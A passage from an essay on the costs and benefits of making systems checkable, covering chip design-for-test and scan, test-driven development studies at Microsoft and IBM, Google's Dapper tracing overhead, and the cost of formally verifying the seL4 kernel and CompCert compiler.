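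Their memory example had the opposite result. Memory testers are expensive, and self-test greatly reduces the time spent on them, so the firm pays for extra design work once and then saves money on every chip. Self-test for memory therefore saves money overall, except at low volumes.

Both results depend on strong assumptions. Lu and Wu assume that self-test makes the logic chip's tests 590 times shorter, an average over benchmark circuits whose improvement ranged from none to about a thousandfold. They also assume that reaching the market early is very valuable. If a product's sales grow and then hold steady over a total of 20 months, their formula adds about 10% to the revenue from that period for each month saved. However, they use the yield formula without clustering, which exaggerates the cost of extra area. For memory, their formula gives an added area below 0.01% at a capacity of a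 million, far less than the 3% to 5% that the previous section reported for self-test of memories and other regular blocks.

*Estimating the economic benefits of DFT* (Butler, 1999) argues that analysts should count the costs a firm avoids as well as those it pays. Butler worked at Texas Instruments and applied this method to scan on the TMS320C80, a complex chip made in large numbers. He calculated large returns, some gained once per design and others on every chip. But he cautions that all his numbers are examples and do not come from the company's manufacturing records, so the paper mainly shows how to do the calculation rather than how much Texas Instruments earned.

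Wang and Knight (2002), in *Economic evaluation of design-for-test alternatives for microelectronics products*, found that DFT had an economic benefit for all but relatively simple chips. In their case studies, a mixture of scan and self-test reduced total cost by improving fault coverage, and in most cases this justified the extra design work and a slight loss of speed. This fits the other models better than it first appears to. A simple chip is cheap to test anyway, so DFT can save little, whereas a complex chip may be nearly impossible to test without it. Under Lu and Wu's threshold, sales volume also matters, because a firm selling many millions of copies has more reason to avoid adding silicon to each one.

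### Early adopters and holdouts

IBM adopted scan early. Its engineers Eichelberger and Williams described the company's method, level-sensitive scan design, in *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977). The method combines a scan chain with a rule that a circuit's correct operation must not depend on how quickly signals rise and fall. The rule excludes some designs that would have worked, but Eichelberger and Williams said the method would simplify testing, diagnosis and field service (repairs at the customer's site).

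By 1982 engineers could choose among several methods. *Design for Testability—A Survey* (Williams and Parker, 1982) covers IBM's version of scan, three alternatives, and forms of self-test that compress a circuit's responses into a short signature. Williams and Parker expected some of the newer methods to appear soon in new designs.

Many designers still did without any of them. According to a 1995 article in Electronic Design, when a typical chip had only a few thousand gates, designers finished the circuit first and then left a test engineer or the manufacturer to work out how to test it. The article still advised that designs with fewer than 10,000 gates generally did not need a structured method such as scan, that designs with 10,000 to 20,000 gates might benefit from one, and that larger designs usually needed one to reach high fault coverage.

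Designers of the fastest processors resisted scan longer. To reach a high clock rate, they put very few gates between one set of storage cells and the next, which increases scan's overhead in both area and speed. In *Defect-Based Test* (1999), Intel engineers Sengupta, Kundu and colleagues judged full scan "often too expensive" for such designs in area, speed or both.

These companies made their chips testable in other ways. *Alpha 21164 testability strategy* (Bhavsar and Edmondson, 1997) describes a custom approach for a fast processor from Digital Equipment Corporation. It used self-test and self-repair, supported by hardware and software, to meet the company's targets for schedule, quality and cost. *Pentium Pro processor design for test and debug* (Carbine and Feltham, 1998) reports that Intel combined a custom method that took up little chip area with handwritten tests.

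Intel's hand-written tests were functional tests, which run the processor at full speed through its normal pins and check that it behaves correctly. According to Sengupta and colleagues, such tests can apply millions of patterns in a few milliseconds. Functional tests also catch defects that nobody thought to model, and industry data that Sengupta and colleagues cite show that fewer bad chips escape them than escape other kinds of test. Intel therefore kept its chips small and fast without accepting poor quality, but it had to pay for skilled test writers and expensive testers.

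By 1999 that arrangement was breaking down. Sengupta and colleagues report that the effort of writing tests by hand had grown exponentially over several generations of processors. A test could reach a small block only through the rest of the processor, so the test writer had to understand both. Sengupta and colleagues concluded that writing tests by hand would not be feasible for future processors and that Intel would have to rely on automatic test generation, which needs much better access to the inside of the chip.

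Intel Technology Journal (2004) listed a new test system called Full Hold-Scan among the innovations in Intel's latest Pentium 4. The processor had a 31-stage pipeline, which split the work on each instruction into 31 steps with storage cells between them. If Full Hold-Scan connected most of those cells into scan chains, as its name suggests, Intel had accepted scan on the kind of design for which its engineers had recently found the overhead too high.

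### What changed

Cheaper transistors lowered the cost of adding test circuitry, but they do not by themselves explain why chip makers accepted the overhead, because transistors became cheaper for everyone. A competitor that left out scan would still have had a smaller chip, by about the same percentage as when transistors were expensive.

Transistors became cheaper, but testing did not. Sengupta and colleagues cite a 1997 industry forecast that within two decades testing a transistor would cost more than making one. Functional testers were a large part of the problem because they had to drive many pins at high speed with very accurate timing, and they quickly became obsolete. Electronic Design puts the price of most commercial testers at $2 million to $3 million. Scan lets manufacturers use simpler testers that contact fewer pins at lower speeds, so they could save on test equipment by using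 extra silicon, which was getting cheaper.

Savings in engineers' time also made the overhead easier to accept. Electronic Design cites surveys in which adding test features and generating patterns took up 40% of the development time of an application-specific chip, one made to a customer's own design. Seven years later, Illman estimated that adding scan and generating tests for a block of 50,000 gates took about one day, compared with about six person-months to write and check the block's design and four person-weeks to lay it out. On a design with about four million gates, the final run of the test generator needed four days of computing time, compared with more than 300 days for layout and related checks. These figures come from different kinds of project, so they do not measure a trend, but they show how little design time scan needed once the software was good enough.

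The software also helped decide which form of scan survived. Partial scan, which connects only some of the flip-flops, had looked like a sensible compromise, and in experiments by Lin and colleagues it often added very little area. *The economics of scan-path design for testability* discusses one practical difficulty, that flip-flops outside the chain must keep their contents while data shifts through it, which requires extra circuits. According to Illman, engineers had largely abandoned partial scan by 2002 because the test-generation algorithms for it were unreliable. They accepted a larger overhead to make testing predictable, since partial scan sometimes left them with an untestable circuit.

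Customers' limits on defects also pushed chip makers to accept the overhead. According to Electronic Design, very high fault coverage is nearly impossible to reach by brute force, without a testable design and an automatic test generator. A chip maker whose customers would accept only a few hundred bad chips per million had to reach that level either through scan or, as Intel did, through a great deal of manual work.

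Chip makers did not accept every kind of test hardware so readily. Illman, who defended scan, opposed a proposed standard for putting wrapper logic around each block of a chip. The wrappers would add two multiplexer delays to every path between blocks, often the slowest paths on the chip, and would stop design software from merging logic across block boundaries. He saw little need for them when a generator could produce tests for the whole chip at once. He also doubted that self-test for logic would suit most large chips, because a single unpredictable value can spoil the compressed result. Wrappers became common anyway, and generating tests for the whole chip at once now takes substantial resources on chips as large as AI accelerators.

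### Whether the firm that paid also bore the faults

One explanation for scan's survival is that the firm paying for it also saved money on the faults it prevented. IBM fits this explanation well. It made chips for its own computers and sent its own engineers to repair those computers, so a chip that failed at a customer's site cost IBM money. If the rule of ten is roughly right, IBM had a strong reason to accept a larger chip, and its 1977 paper listed field service among the purposes of its design method.

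Application-specific chips also fit, although the roles are different. The customer designs the chip, pays the manufacturer for its area, and builds it into a product, so a bad chip makes the customer's own circuit board fail. Electronic Design therefore advises customers who want the lowest cost over the product's life to give the manufacturer tests with high fault coverage. The author worked for a company that made such chips and would have found testable designs easier to manufacture, but customers had a real interest in testability too.

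Intel's reasons were different. Sengupta and colleagues explain its move away from functional tests mainly by the cost of testers and of writing tests. They expected that the change might let more bad chips through, because scan-based tests apply fewer patterns, usually at lower speed, and miss some defects that functional tests catch by accident. They proposed new tests aimed at likely physical defects to make up for this. Since Intel adopted scan despite worrying that quality would suffer, avoiding the cost of faults was not its main reason.

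Lu and Wu's model leaves out the cost of bad chips that reach customers. Even so, it shows self-test saving money on memories at most volumes and on their logic chip up to about four million copies. Scan and self-test saved the manufacturer money before it sold any chips. The cost of faults strengthened the case for DFT, but many firms could justify DFT without it.

A manufacturer that sells to other companies usually bears only part of the cost of a bad chip. The buyer may return the chip, but it has already paid to find the fault and repair the product. UMBC notes that some failed chips never come back, that others are damaged in handling, and that collecting enough data takes about a year. A manufacturer could therefore ship too many bad chips for some time before it knew. The limit of 500 bad chips in a million helps because the buyer can hold the manufacturer to it, and the manufacturer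 can estimate its rate of bad chips from its own test results.

Conflict between design engineers and test engineers within a firm can also hinder testability. A design team judged on speed and area gains little from making the test team's work easier. Electronic Design recommends that, before design begins, the firm write a commitment to testability and a minimum fault coverage into the chip's requirements, and choose a technology with enough spare speed and gates to absorb the overhead. The designers then have to meet the test target as well as the speed target.

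A fault in a car's chip can injure people who had no part in buying the chip. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, first appeared in 2011 and sets targets for how thoroughly hardware must detect its own faults. For the most dangerous kinds of failure, such as a loss of steering or braking, the targets are 99% for faults that could cause harm directly and 90% for latent faults. A latent fault has no effect at first, but it might, for example, disable a circuit used only to detect errors elsewhere, so that the next error goes undetected.

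A factory test cannot find a latent fault that develops after the car is sold. The standard lets designers choose the method, but many automotive chips meet the targets by running built-in self-test each time the car starts, often through the same scan chains that the factory used. The self-test adds chip area and lengthens start-up, and it may save the chip maker nothing on factory testing. Car makers commonly require their suppliers to follow the standard, so a chip maker cannot win such an order with a cheaper chip that lacks fault detection.

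## Software written to be tested and traced

Copying a program costs almost nothing, so a software firm, unlike a chip maker, pays for testability mainly once, in its programmers' time. A program that records its own activity while customers use it is an exception, because it does a little extra work on each request.

Most software tests run part of a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A unit test does this for one small part, often a single function. Unlike a machine-checked proof, a set of tests covers only the inputs someone thought to try.

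### What makes code testable

Code is easiest to test when it consists of small units that receive everything they depend on from outside, produce the same result every time for the same inputs, and leave that result where a test can read it. Passing in dependencies this way, which programmers call dependency injection, provides controllability, and a visible result provides observability.

Suppose a library charges 25 cents for each day a book is overdue. A programmer might write:

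```python
def late_fee(loan_id):
    loan = live_database.get(loan_id)
    days = (date.today() - loan.due).days
    return 25 * max(0, days)
```

To test this function, the programmer has to put a loan with a known due date into the library's live database, and the right answer changes every day. A more testable version separates the arithmetic from the lookup:

```python
def late_fee(due, today):
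    return 25 * max(0, (today - due).days)

def late_fee_for(loan_id, database, clock):
    loan = database.get(loan_id)
    return late_fee(loan.due, clock.today())
```

A test can now call `late_fee` with a due date of 1 March and a current date of 5 March and check that the result is 100 cents. The test needs no database and gives the same result whenever it runs. The new version is one line longer, but it has a second function, and every part of the program that calls `late_fee_for` must now supply a database and a clock. The extra running time is negligible compared with the database lookup.

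Programmers cannot calculate fault coverage as chip engineers do, because they have no list of possible faults. They usually measure code coverage instead, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, although a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. Chang reports in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, an article for Microsoft Research, that code coverage at Microsoft was not the best predictor of failures after release. Nachiappan Nagappan, one of the researchers, pointed out that even if tests run 99% of the code, customers may spend most of their time using the other 1%. Studies of the value of testing therefore tend to count defects.

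### The Microsoft and IBM teams

Test-driven development (TDD) makes testability part of daily programming. In a cycle that takes minutes, the programmer writes a small test, runs it to see it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, and tidies the code before writing the next test. A programmer who follows this cycle strictly never writes code that is impossible to test.

The best-known figures for the extra work of writing software to be tested come from a 2008 study by Nagappan and three colleagues, who compared one team at IBM and three at Microsoft that used test-driven development with similar teams that did not. According to InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009), the two teams in each pair used the same programming languages and worked under the same higher-level manager. None of the teams knew during development that they would be studied.

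The researchers counted the defects found before release in each thousand lines of code. *Study on benefits of TDD*, a blog post, reproduces the results for each team. The IBM team, which wrote device drivers, had 39% fewer defects than its counterpart. The reductions at Microsoft were 62% for a Windows team, 76% for an MSN team and 91% for a Visual Studio team. (Chang gives the range as 60% to 90%, which fits Microsoft's teams but not IBM's.)

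The teams' managers estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer. These estimates were subjective, so they are much weaker evidence than the defect counts. Larger increases in development time did not clearly go with larger drops in defects. The MSN team's estimate was the lowest, at 15%, yet its defects fell by more than those of the IBM team, whose estimate was 15% to 20%.

Nagappan told Chang that a 35% increase in development time would add four months to a year's work, "which is huge", but that better code would greatly reduce maintenance after release. According to InfoQ, the teams agreed that lower maintenance costs made up for the delay. But the study's defect counts stop at release, so this saving is the teams' opinion. The 15% to 35% increase doesn't account for time saved on maintenance, so the net increase could be well below that or even negative.

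The teams also chose TDD for themselves. Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, a review of the study, considers it one of the stronger ones but notes that nobody at Microsoft enforced the practice. Programmers who volunteer for a demanding routine may already be more careful, and Aranda leaves open whether TDD would work as well if managers required it. *Test Driven Development and the Meaning of Done*, a blog post, argues that the other teams might have removed just as many defects if they had also taken 15% to 35% longer. The study can't separate the effect of writing tests first from the effect of spending more time.

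Earlier studies at the two companies found similar results, though they share researchers with the 2008 study and may share some projects. *Evaluating the efficacy of test-driven development* (2006) covers one project in Microsoft's Windows division and one in MSN. Quality more than doubled, and writing the tests took at least 15% extra time at the start. In *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, Maximilien and Williams reported that a project had about half the defects of a similar earlier system and finished on time with little loss of productivity.

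### What the experiments found

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving programmers the same task and assigning some of them to use TDD. George did this in *Analysis and Quantification of Test Driven Development Approach*, with 24 professionals working in pairs at three companies. Pairs using TDD passed 18% more of the experimenter's tests and took about 16% longer. The other pairs were supposed to write automated tests after finishing their code, but often didn't. Some of the 16% is therefore the time it takes to write tests, whether before or after the code.

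In *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, Rafique and Misic (2013) pooled the results of 27 studies. They found that test-driven development (TDD) slightly improved external quality, which is how well a program does what its users need, and had little or no effect on productivity. Both the gain in quality and the loss of productivity were much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones. Productivity also fell further where the TDD group put much more effort into testing than the comparison group, which again suggests that the tests themselves take up much of the extra time.

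Later experiments made a stricter comparison, between TDD and iterative test-last development. In the test-last method, programmers work in the same short cycles but write each test just after the code it checks, so only the order differs. In *An Industry Experiment on the Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality*, Tosun, Dieste and colleagues trained 24 professionals from one software company and had them try both methods. Quality did not differ significantly. With TDD, the programmers were more productive on a simple task but much less productive on a complex one that involved existing code. However, they did the complex task only with TDD, so its difficulty may explain the drop.

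In *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020) compared test-driven development (TDD) with iterative test-last development in 12 experiments, with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. They scored each program by the percentage of a fixed set of tests that it passed. Programmers new to TDD did slightly better with test-last, but the difference was not statistically significant. Professionals' scores dropped more than students' when they switched to TDD. Santos and colleagues suggest that professionals may be more attached to their usual methods, or that their scores may have had more room to drop because they did better with test-last.

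### Why the case studies and experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared TDD with. Santos and colleagues list 36 earlier studies. Most compared TDD with a waterfall process, in which programmers write all the code before testing it. Only five compared it with iterative test-last, in which programmers write a small piece of code and then test it before moving on. Of the four that report a numerical effect on quality, three found effects within 4% of zero and one found an improvement of 96%. A team that moves from waterfall to TDD gains both short cycles and early tests, and the improvement may come from the short cycles. If so, a firm can get most of the benefit without making its programmers write tests first.

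The studies also differ in length and in their participants. *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* (Ghafari, Gross and colleagues, 2020) found that participants had usually practised TDD for a few days to a few months, and that most studies set small artificial tasks in new programs. Such a study records the effort of learning TDD but ends before anyone has to repair or extend the code. A case study over several years can capture the effort saved later, but its two teams differ in more than their use of TDD.

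*Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* (2024) suggests that differences in how quality is measured explain part of the conflict. Experimenters usually judge quality by how many of their own acceptance tests a program passes, so a different set of tests can give a different result.

The experiments are good evidence that writing tests before the code, rather than shortly after it, makes little difference to beginners over a few hours. They provide little evidence about how much time testing adds, because the programmers in the stricter comparisons wrote tests under both methods. The managers' estimate of 15% to 35% and George's 16% are still relevant to that question, because both come from comparisons with groups that probably tested less.

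Neither figure includes test maintenance. Ghafari and colleagues cite a study of a financial program whose tests grew much faster than the program over eight years of development. Programmers had to clean up the tests and decide which ones to run first. A chip's testable design stays fixed once the chip goes into production, but a program's tests need changing whenever someone deliberately changes what the program does.

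### How many programmers keep to it

*A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice in Industry* (Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien, 2007) followed an IBM team that used TDD for five years and more than ten releases. The team's software was of better quality throughout that period than before it adopted TDD. According to Tosun and colleagues, the team spent considerable time on TDD at first and recovered it later through more robust code.

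Such teams are rare. Ghafari and colleagues report on a project that monitored 2,443 developers over two and a half years. Only 2.2% of the sessions in which developers ran tests contained strict TDD, and even developers who said they practised it did so only some of the time. In another study, 0.8% of 256,572 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub showed signs of TDD. All of those projects contained test files, though, so the programmers found tests worth keeping even when they did not write them first.

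In one survey that Tosun and colleagues cite, professionals said they would like to use TDD significantly more than they did. A review that Ghafari and colleagues cite lists longer development time among seven obstacles to adoption, along with lack of experience and old code without tests. Tight deadlines are plausibly part of the reason professionals use TDD less than they would like. The blog post on the meaning of "done" quotes Jamie Zawinski, an early Netscape programmer, who said that with six weeks to build a complete product he would have to cut something, and that unit tests were not critical. But that is one person's recollection, and the surveys do not separate deadline pressure from inexperience or dislike of the method.

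A programmer in Zawinski's position has to write tests before the deadline, but much of the saving comes after it. The same firm usually does the extra work and gets the saving, but if it misses its market, it may never have a later version to maintain. Early sales also matter in Lu and Wu's model of self-test, but there the test hardware brought the product out sooner.

### Test-induced design damage

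Making a program testable can also make it less clear. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, made this argument in two essays. In *TDD is dead. Long live testing*, Hansson (2014) compares writing tests first to training wheels, because the practice taught him to think about testing and he soon left it behind. He still values tests but objects to the rule that they must be written first.

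His second essay, *Test-induced design damage*, attacks the maxim that code must be badly designed if it is hard to test in isolation, away from slow parts such as a database. He accepts that such code sometimes has a real flaw, such as one unit doing several unrelated jobs, but denies that it always does. Programmers who believe the maxim add layers of indirection to good code so that tests can bypass the database, which makes the code harder to read.

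Hansson thinks that requiring every unit to be testable in isolation sometimes rules out the clearest program, the same kind of loss described for chips and plans. The rule excludes the first version of the late-fee function, which reads the database and the clock directly. Little is lost in that case, but in a program with hundreds of such functions, someone who wants to know what happens when a reader returns a book may have to follow the request through several layers that exist only for the tests.

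Hansson's main example was a talk by the programmer Jim Weirich, who had shown how to separate an application's business rules from the Rails code around them. Robert Martin defended Weirich in *Design Damage* (2014). Martin argued that Weirich separated the code to help the application grow, since Weirich had said that Rails' defaults do not suit growing applications. If Martin is right, the extra layers are there to make future changes easier, and attributing them all to testing overstates how much extra code testability requires. Hansson could still reply that many applications never grow enough to need those layers.

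*How testability can help*, another reply, treats testability as a sign of qualities that are harder to see, such as whether a program's parts can work separately or in new combinations. A test uses the code in a second place, so a programmer who writes one finds out early whether the code works outside its original context. This is a good reason to pay attention when code is hard to test, but a weaker reason to insist on testability everywhere, because a programmer can satisfy any such proxy without improving what it stands for. For example, wrapping a muddled function in three layers of indirection may make it testable without making it any clearer.

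*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love TDD*, a personal essay, takes the stricter position that untestable code is generally badly designed. On that view, requiring code to be testable sacrifices nothing, since the rule forbids only bad programs. Kent Beck, who popularised TDD, took a more moderate view in conversations with Hansson and the software writer Martin Fowler. According to Thoughtworks' (2014) summary of the second conversation, Hansson blamed TDD for the excessive indirection, while Beck attributed it more to the quality of people's design decisions. Beck's view implies that a good designer can find a testable program that is also clear.

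None of these writers measured the damage. The nearest evidence is on internal quality, which researchers estimate from how complex the code is and how heavily its parts depend on each other. Ghafari and colleagues describe a review in which some studies found better internal quality with TDD and others found worse. A large effect in either direction would probably have produced a more consistent pattern. But these measures capture readability poorly, and most of the studies involved small programs with little design to damage.

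A programmer can also avoid the exclusion by leaving the direct version of the late-fee function alone and testing it against a real database filled with sample loans, with the computer's clock set to a known date. These tests run more slowly, and their failures are harder to trace to a particular part, but the code needs no extra layers. Intel did something similar when it tested its processors through their ordinary pins. As databases and computers get faster, so do these tests, and firms have to exclude fewer good designs for being impractical to check.

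### The running cost of tracing

Unit tests cannot reproduce everything that happens when thousands of programs work together. A single web search may pass through many machines, and if the answer is slow, engineers need to know which step caused the delay. Google built a system called Dapper to record these steps. Dapper gives a request an identifier that follows it from program to program. Each program records when its part of the work started and finished and which program requested it. Engineers can assemble these records, called a trace, into a tree that shows where the time went.

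In the 2010 paper that introduced Dapper, Google's engineers measured how a web-search cluster performed when Dapper traced different shares of its requests. They compared the average latency (the time to answer a request) and the throughput (the number of requests answered per second) with those of the same cluster without tracing.

| Requests traced | Change in latency | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
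| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

The effect of tracing was already too small to distinguish from experimental error (2.5% for latency and 0.15% for throughput) when one request in 16 was traced. Tracing every request would have seriously burdened a search engine, where users notice delays. Early production versions of Dapper traced about one request in 1,024.

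Google kept the overhead this low partly so that nobody would have a reason to turn tracing off, according to *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (2018), a reader's notes on the Dapper paper. The engineers also put the recording code, about 2,000 lines, into libraries that Google's programs already shared, so most programmers got tracing without doing anything. By the time of the paper, according to another summary, Dapper had been in production for two years, nearly every process at Google supported it, and only a handful of applications needed manual adjustment. TDD requires each programmer to work differently every few minutes, and far fewer programmers have kept it up.

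Sampling saves money but misses most rare events. If a service handles ten million requests a day and one in 100,000 goes wrong, there are 100 bad requests a day. Dapper would record about six of them a day if it traced one request in 16, but only about one every ten days if it traced one in 1,024. Google could accept this because a common cause of slowness recurs often in a busy service, and engineers need only a few examples to find it. A checker that has to approve each plan before anyone carries it out cannot save money this way, because it might skip a harmful one.

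## Software and mathematics written to be proved

A test of the late-fee function checks one pair of dates, but a proof can cover every pair. To prove the function correct, a programmer first writes a specification, a statement in formal logic of what the function must do. Here the specification would require that, for any due date and current date, the result is 25 times the number of days overdue, or zero if the book is not late. The programmer then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, in steps small enough for a computer to check.

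Finding such a proof takes skill, and the software that helps people do it may be large and complicated. Checking a finished proof is much simpler. A proof checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so it can be a small program that people inspect closely. Nobody has to trust the person or machine that found the proof, because the checker will reject a faulty one.

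A proof checker is therefore a clear example of a weak checker verifying the work of a far more capable author. Requiring proof is also the strictest form of the restriction considered here, because a firm that ships only proved programs gives up every correct program whose proof nobody can find or afford.

### How the seL4 proof works

The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so an error in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it provides only basic services, such as passing messages between programs and deciding which program runs next. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel follows its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

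The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification defines what each operation does but leaves some choices open. For example, it allows the kernel to run any ready program next. An executable specification has the kernel choose by searching lists of programs from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code implements that search with real data structures.

The team proved that for every step the C code can take, the executable specification allows a matching step, and that the two still agree afterwards. They proved the same relationship between the executable specification and the abstract one, so the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids.

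About 80% of the effort in the proof between the two specifications went into proving more than 150 invariants, facts that must be true before and after every kernel operation. One invariant might be that each item in a list points back correctly to the item before it. The team had to show that every operation preserves this, even operations unrelated to the list, because a stray write to memory could corrupt it.

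Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or forgotten updates, but many could still have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

### What the proof cost

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) breaks down the work on the seL4 kernel. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of those years went into general tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years, including the proof. A standard cost model predicts four person-years for a kernel of seL4's size without a proof.

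Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, calculated a much higher cost per line than the team did.

| Software | Cost per line | Source |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, code and proof | $362 | Klein and colleagues |
| A similar kernel built with the same tools (forecast) | $127 | Klein and colleagues |
| seL4, verification | about $700 | Ganssle |
| Software certified to a high security level, EAL6 | $1,000 | Industry rule of thumb, cited by Klein and colleagues |
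| Ordinary firmware | $20–40 | Ganssle |

Ganssle assumed 25 to 30 person-years at $200,000 each and divided the total by the 7,500 lines that the proof covers. The team's figure implies about $139,000 per person-year, with the total divided by all 8,700 lines of C. Neither calculation is wrong, but the results differ by a factor of about two.

seL4 appears to cost 9 to 35 times as much as ordinary firmware, but kernels are harder to write than most firmware. In his microkerneldude blog post *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, compares it with Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that experienced university researchers had written a few years earlier. seL4 cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio. This comparison is fairer because the two kernels do similar jobs, though Heiser has an interest in the result.

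Formal proof may save money for buyers who already pay for high assurance. EAL6 is the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security, and even the highest level does not require a proof that connects the design to the code. seL4 offered stronger evidence at about a third of the price that the rule of thumb gives for EAL6. This comparison is rough, because the rule of thumb is not a measurement and seL4's $362 covers the code and its proof but not certification.

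The team also has to do more proof work whenever it changes the kernel. A small optimisation that took one day to write took two or three days to prove. One larger change, a faster way of replying to messages, affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. But the team no longer has to fix the ordinary programming errors that take up much of other developers' time.

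The Australian government funded NICTA, the research centre where most of the seL4 team worked. No company had to recover the cost of the original 22.7 person-years by selling kernels, so seL4 is weak evidence that a competitive firm would have paid for the first such proof. Later firms can start from the finished tools.

### Designing the kernel around the proof

Klein and colleagues designed the seL4 kernel to keep its proof manageable. They used few global variables because any part of the kernel can change one, so every operation must preserve what the proof assumes about it. Most calls to the kernel have two phases. The first checks the caller's arguments and permissions without changing anything, and the second carries out the request and cannot fail. For these calls, the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation, so nobody has to prove that it would do so correctly.

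They also limited the proof to a kernel running on a single processor core, because proofs about programs that run at the same time are much harder. Drivers for devices such as disks run outside the kernel. The programmers could not use several features of C, including `goto`, calls through function pointers and the address of a local variable, but they usually found another way to write the same thing. For data packed into individual bits, they wrote a tool that generates both the C code and its proof. On the ARM processor, the generated code ran faster than the compiler's own version.

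Some of these restrictions added little burden. Kernels in seL4's family had traditionally avoided interruptions because this improves average speed. The team first wrote the kernel in Haskell, a language that translates easily into the proof software, and then rewrote it by hand in C. They concluded that writing it twice saved money, and they recommend this approach even to developers who do not plan to prove anything.

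Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so the usual measure of speed is the number of processor cycles needed to deliver one. In 2009 an unverified rival, OKL4, took 206 cycles on the seL4 team's hardware with hand-written assembly code. seL4 took 224 with an optimised C routine that the team had not yet proved correct. While working on the proof, the team found that the routine mishandled some rare cases, and adding the missing checks raised the count to 259. Further work brought the proved version down to 227 cycles, while the team's best unproved version took 188.

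The proved version needed about 21% more cycles than the fastest one available. This is a rare case where the loss from excluding something could be measured, because the faster routine existed and the rule kept it out. The team sees no fundamental obstacle to proving the faster routine. They had not done so because each optimisation gains little and often suits only one kind of processor, so the proof might not be worth the effort.

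The loss is larger for interrupts. When a device needs attention, a busy kernel may have to finish its current work first. The team calculated that a device might wait up to 481 microseconds for seL4 to respond. They thought they could achieve about 60 if they dropped the requirement for proof, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial kernel. Reaching 60 would require many more points at which the kernel can stop partway through an operation, and each one needs new invariants that are hard to prove. Half a millisecond is acceptable in many real-time systems, but not all.

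Average speed had been a much bigger problem for earlier projects. Klein and colleagues report that a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1970s made its kernel about ten times slower by simplifying it for verification, and finished only a fifth of the proofs. Verisoft, a more recent project that tried to prove an entire stack of hardware and software correct, accepted a kernel about a hundred times slower. seL4's overhead, measured by the speed of its message passing, was a fifth or less, largely because its designers refused to simplify the kernel where that would slow it down and had better proof tools.

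### CompCert and the choice of comparison

The original seL4 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, made no mistakes. A later proof removed that assumption by checking the translated kernel. The CompCert C compiler takes a more general approach, with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does.

Compilers also optimise programs, rearranging them to run faster. Every optimisation in CompCert needs a proof, so it has fewer of them than GCC, a widely used free compiler that lets users choose how much it optimises.

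| GCC setting | Speed of CompCert's code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | About twice as fast | AbsInt |
| Level 1 | About 90% of GCC's speed | CompCert manual |
| Level 3 | 20% slower | AbsInt |

The level 1 figure comes from CompCert's manual and applies to GCC version 4 on PowerPC processors. The other two figures describe typical embedded processors and come from *Formally verified compilation*, a page by AbsInt, which sells CompCert. An independent benchmark might be less favourable.

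Most programmers would naturally compare CompCert with level 3, and switching to CompCert would slow their programs down. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, a paper on adding optimisations to CompCert, explains that developers of critical aircraft software often switch off almost all optimisation to make certification easier. CompCert makes programs faster than that practice does. The same paper says that CompCert's modest optimisation puts off users whose embedded software is less critical.

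Independent testing supports CompCert's proof. Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers in 2011, and the paper on new optimisations cites their work for the finding that CompCert lacks the middle-end bugs usual in other compilers. The middle end optimises the program after the compiler has read it and before it writes out machine code. A proof should help most there, because optimisations interact in ways that are hard to test. The finding does not extend to the stages outside the proof.

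### Where firms have adopted proof

Proved software has stayed in use, but mostly in fields where failure has severe consequences. AbsInt reports that Airbus is deploying CompCert at its Toulouse plant and that another user, in the energy sector, saved development time and money. Heiser (2026) says seL4 is deployed in security- or safety-critical systems but acknowledges practical obstacles to using it. Abstracts for the seL4 Summit (2026) describe talks on a throwable reconnaissance robot, satellite software and ten years of work with seL4 at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

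One panel at the summit was to discuss a deadlock in which firms will not invest in making formal verification easier until there is a market for it, the market will not grow until regulators require it, and regulators will not require it until it is easier to use. Rules can even penalise a firm that has already verified its software. June Andronick, who leads the seL4 Foundation, found that a draft European security standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a proved kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that looks for memory errors. She proposed three additions that would let proof count as evidence, and the drafters accepted them, though the standard is not yet final.

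### The length of a formal proof

Mathematicians gauge the effort of satisfying a proof checker by the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal proof it follows. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed an early language for machine-checked mathematics. Around 2000, Freek Wiedijk compressed the formal and informal versions of several texts, so that long names and blank space would not distort the comparison, and found factors of about four.

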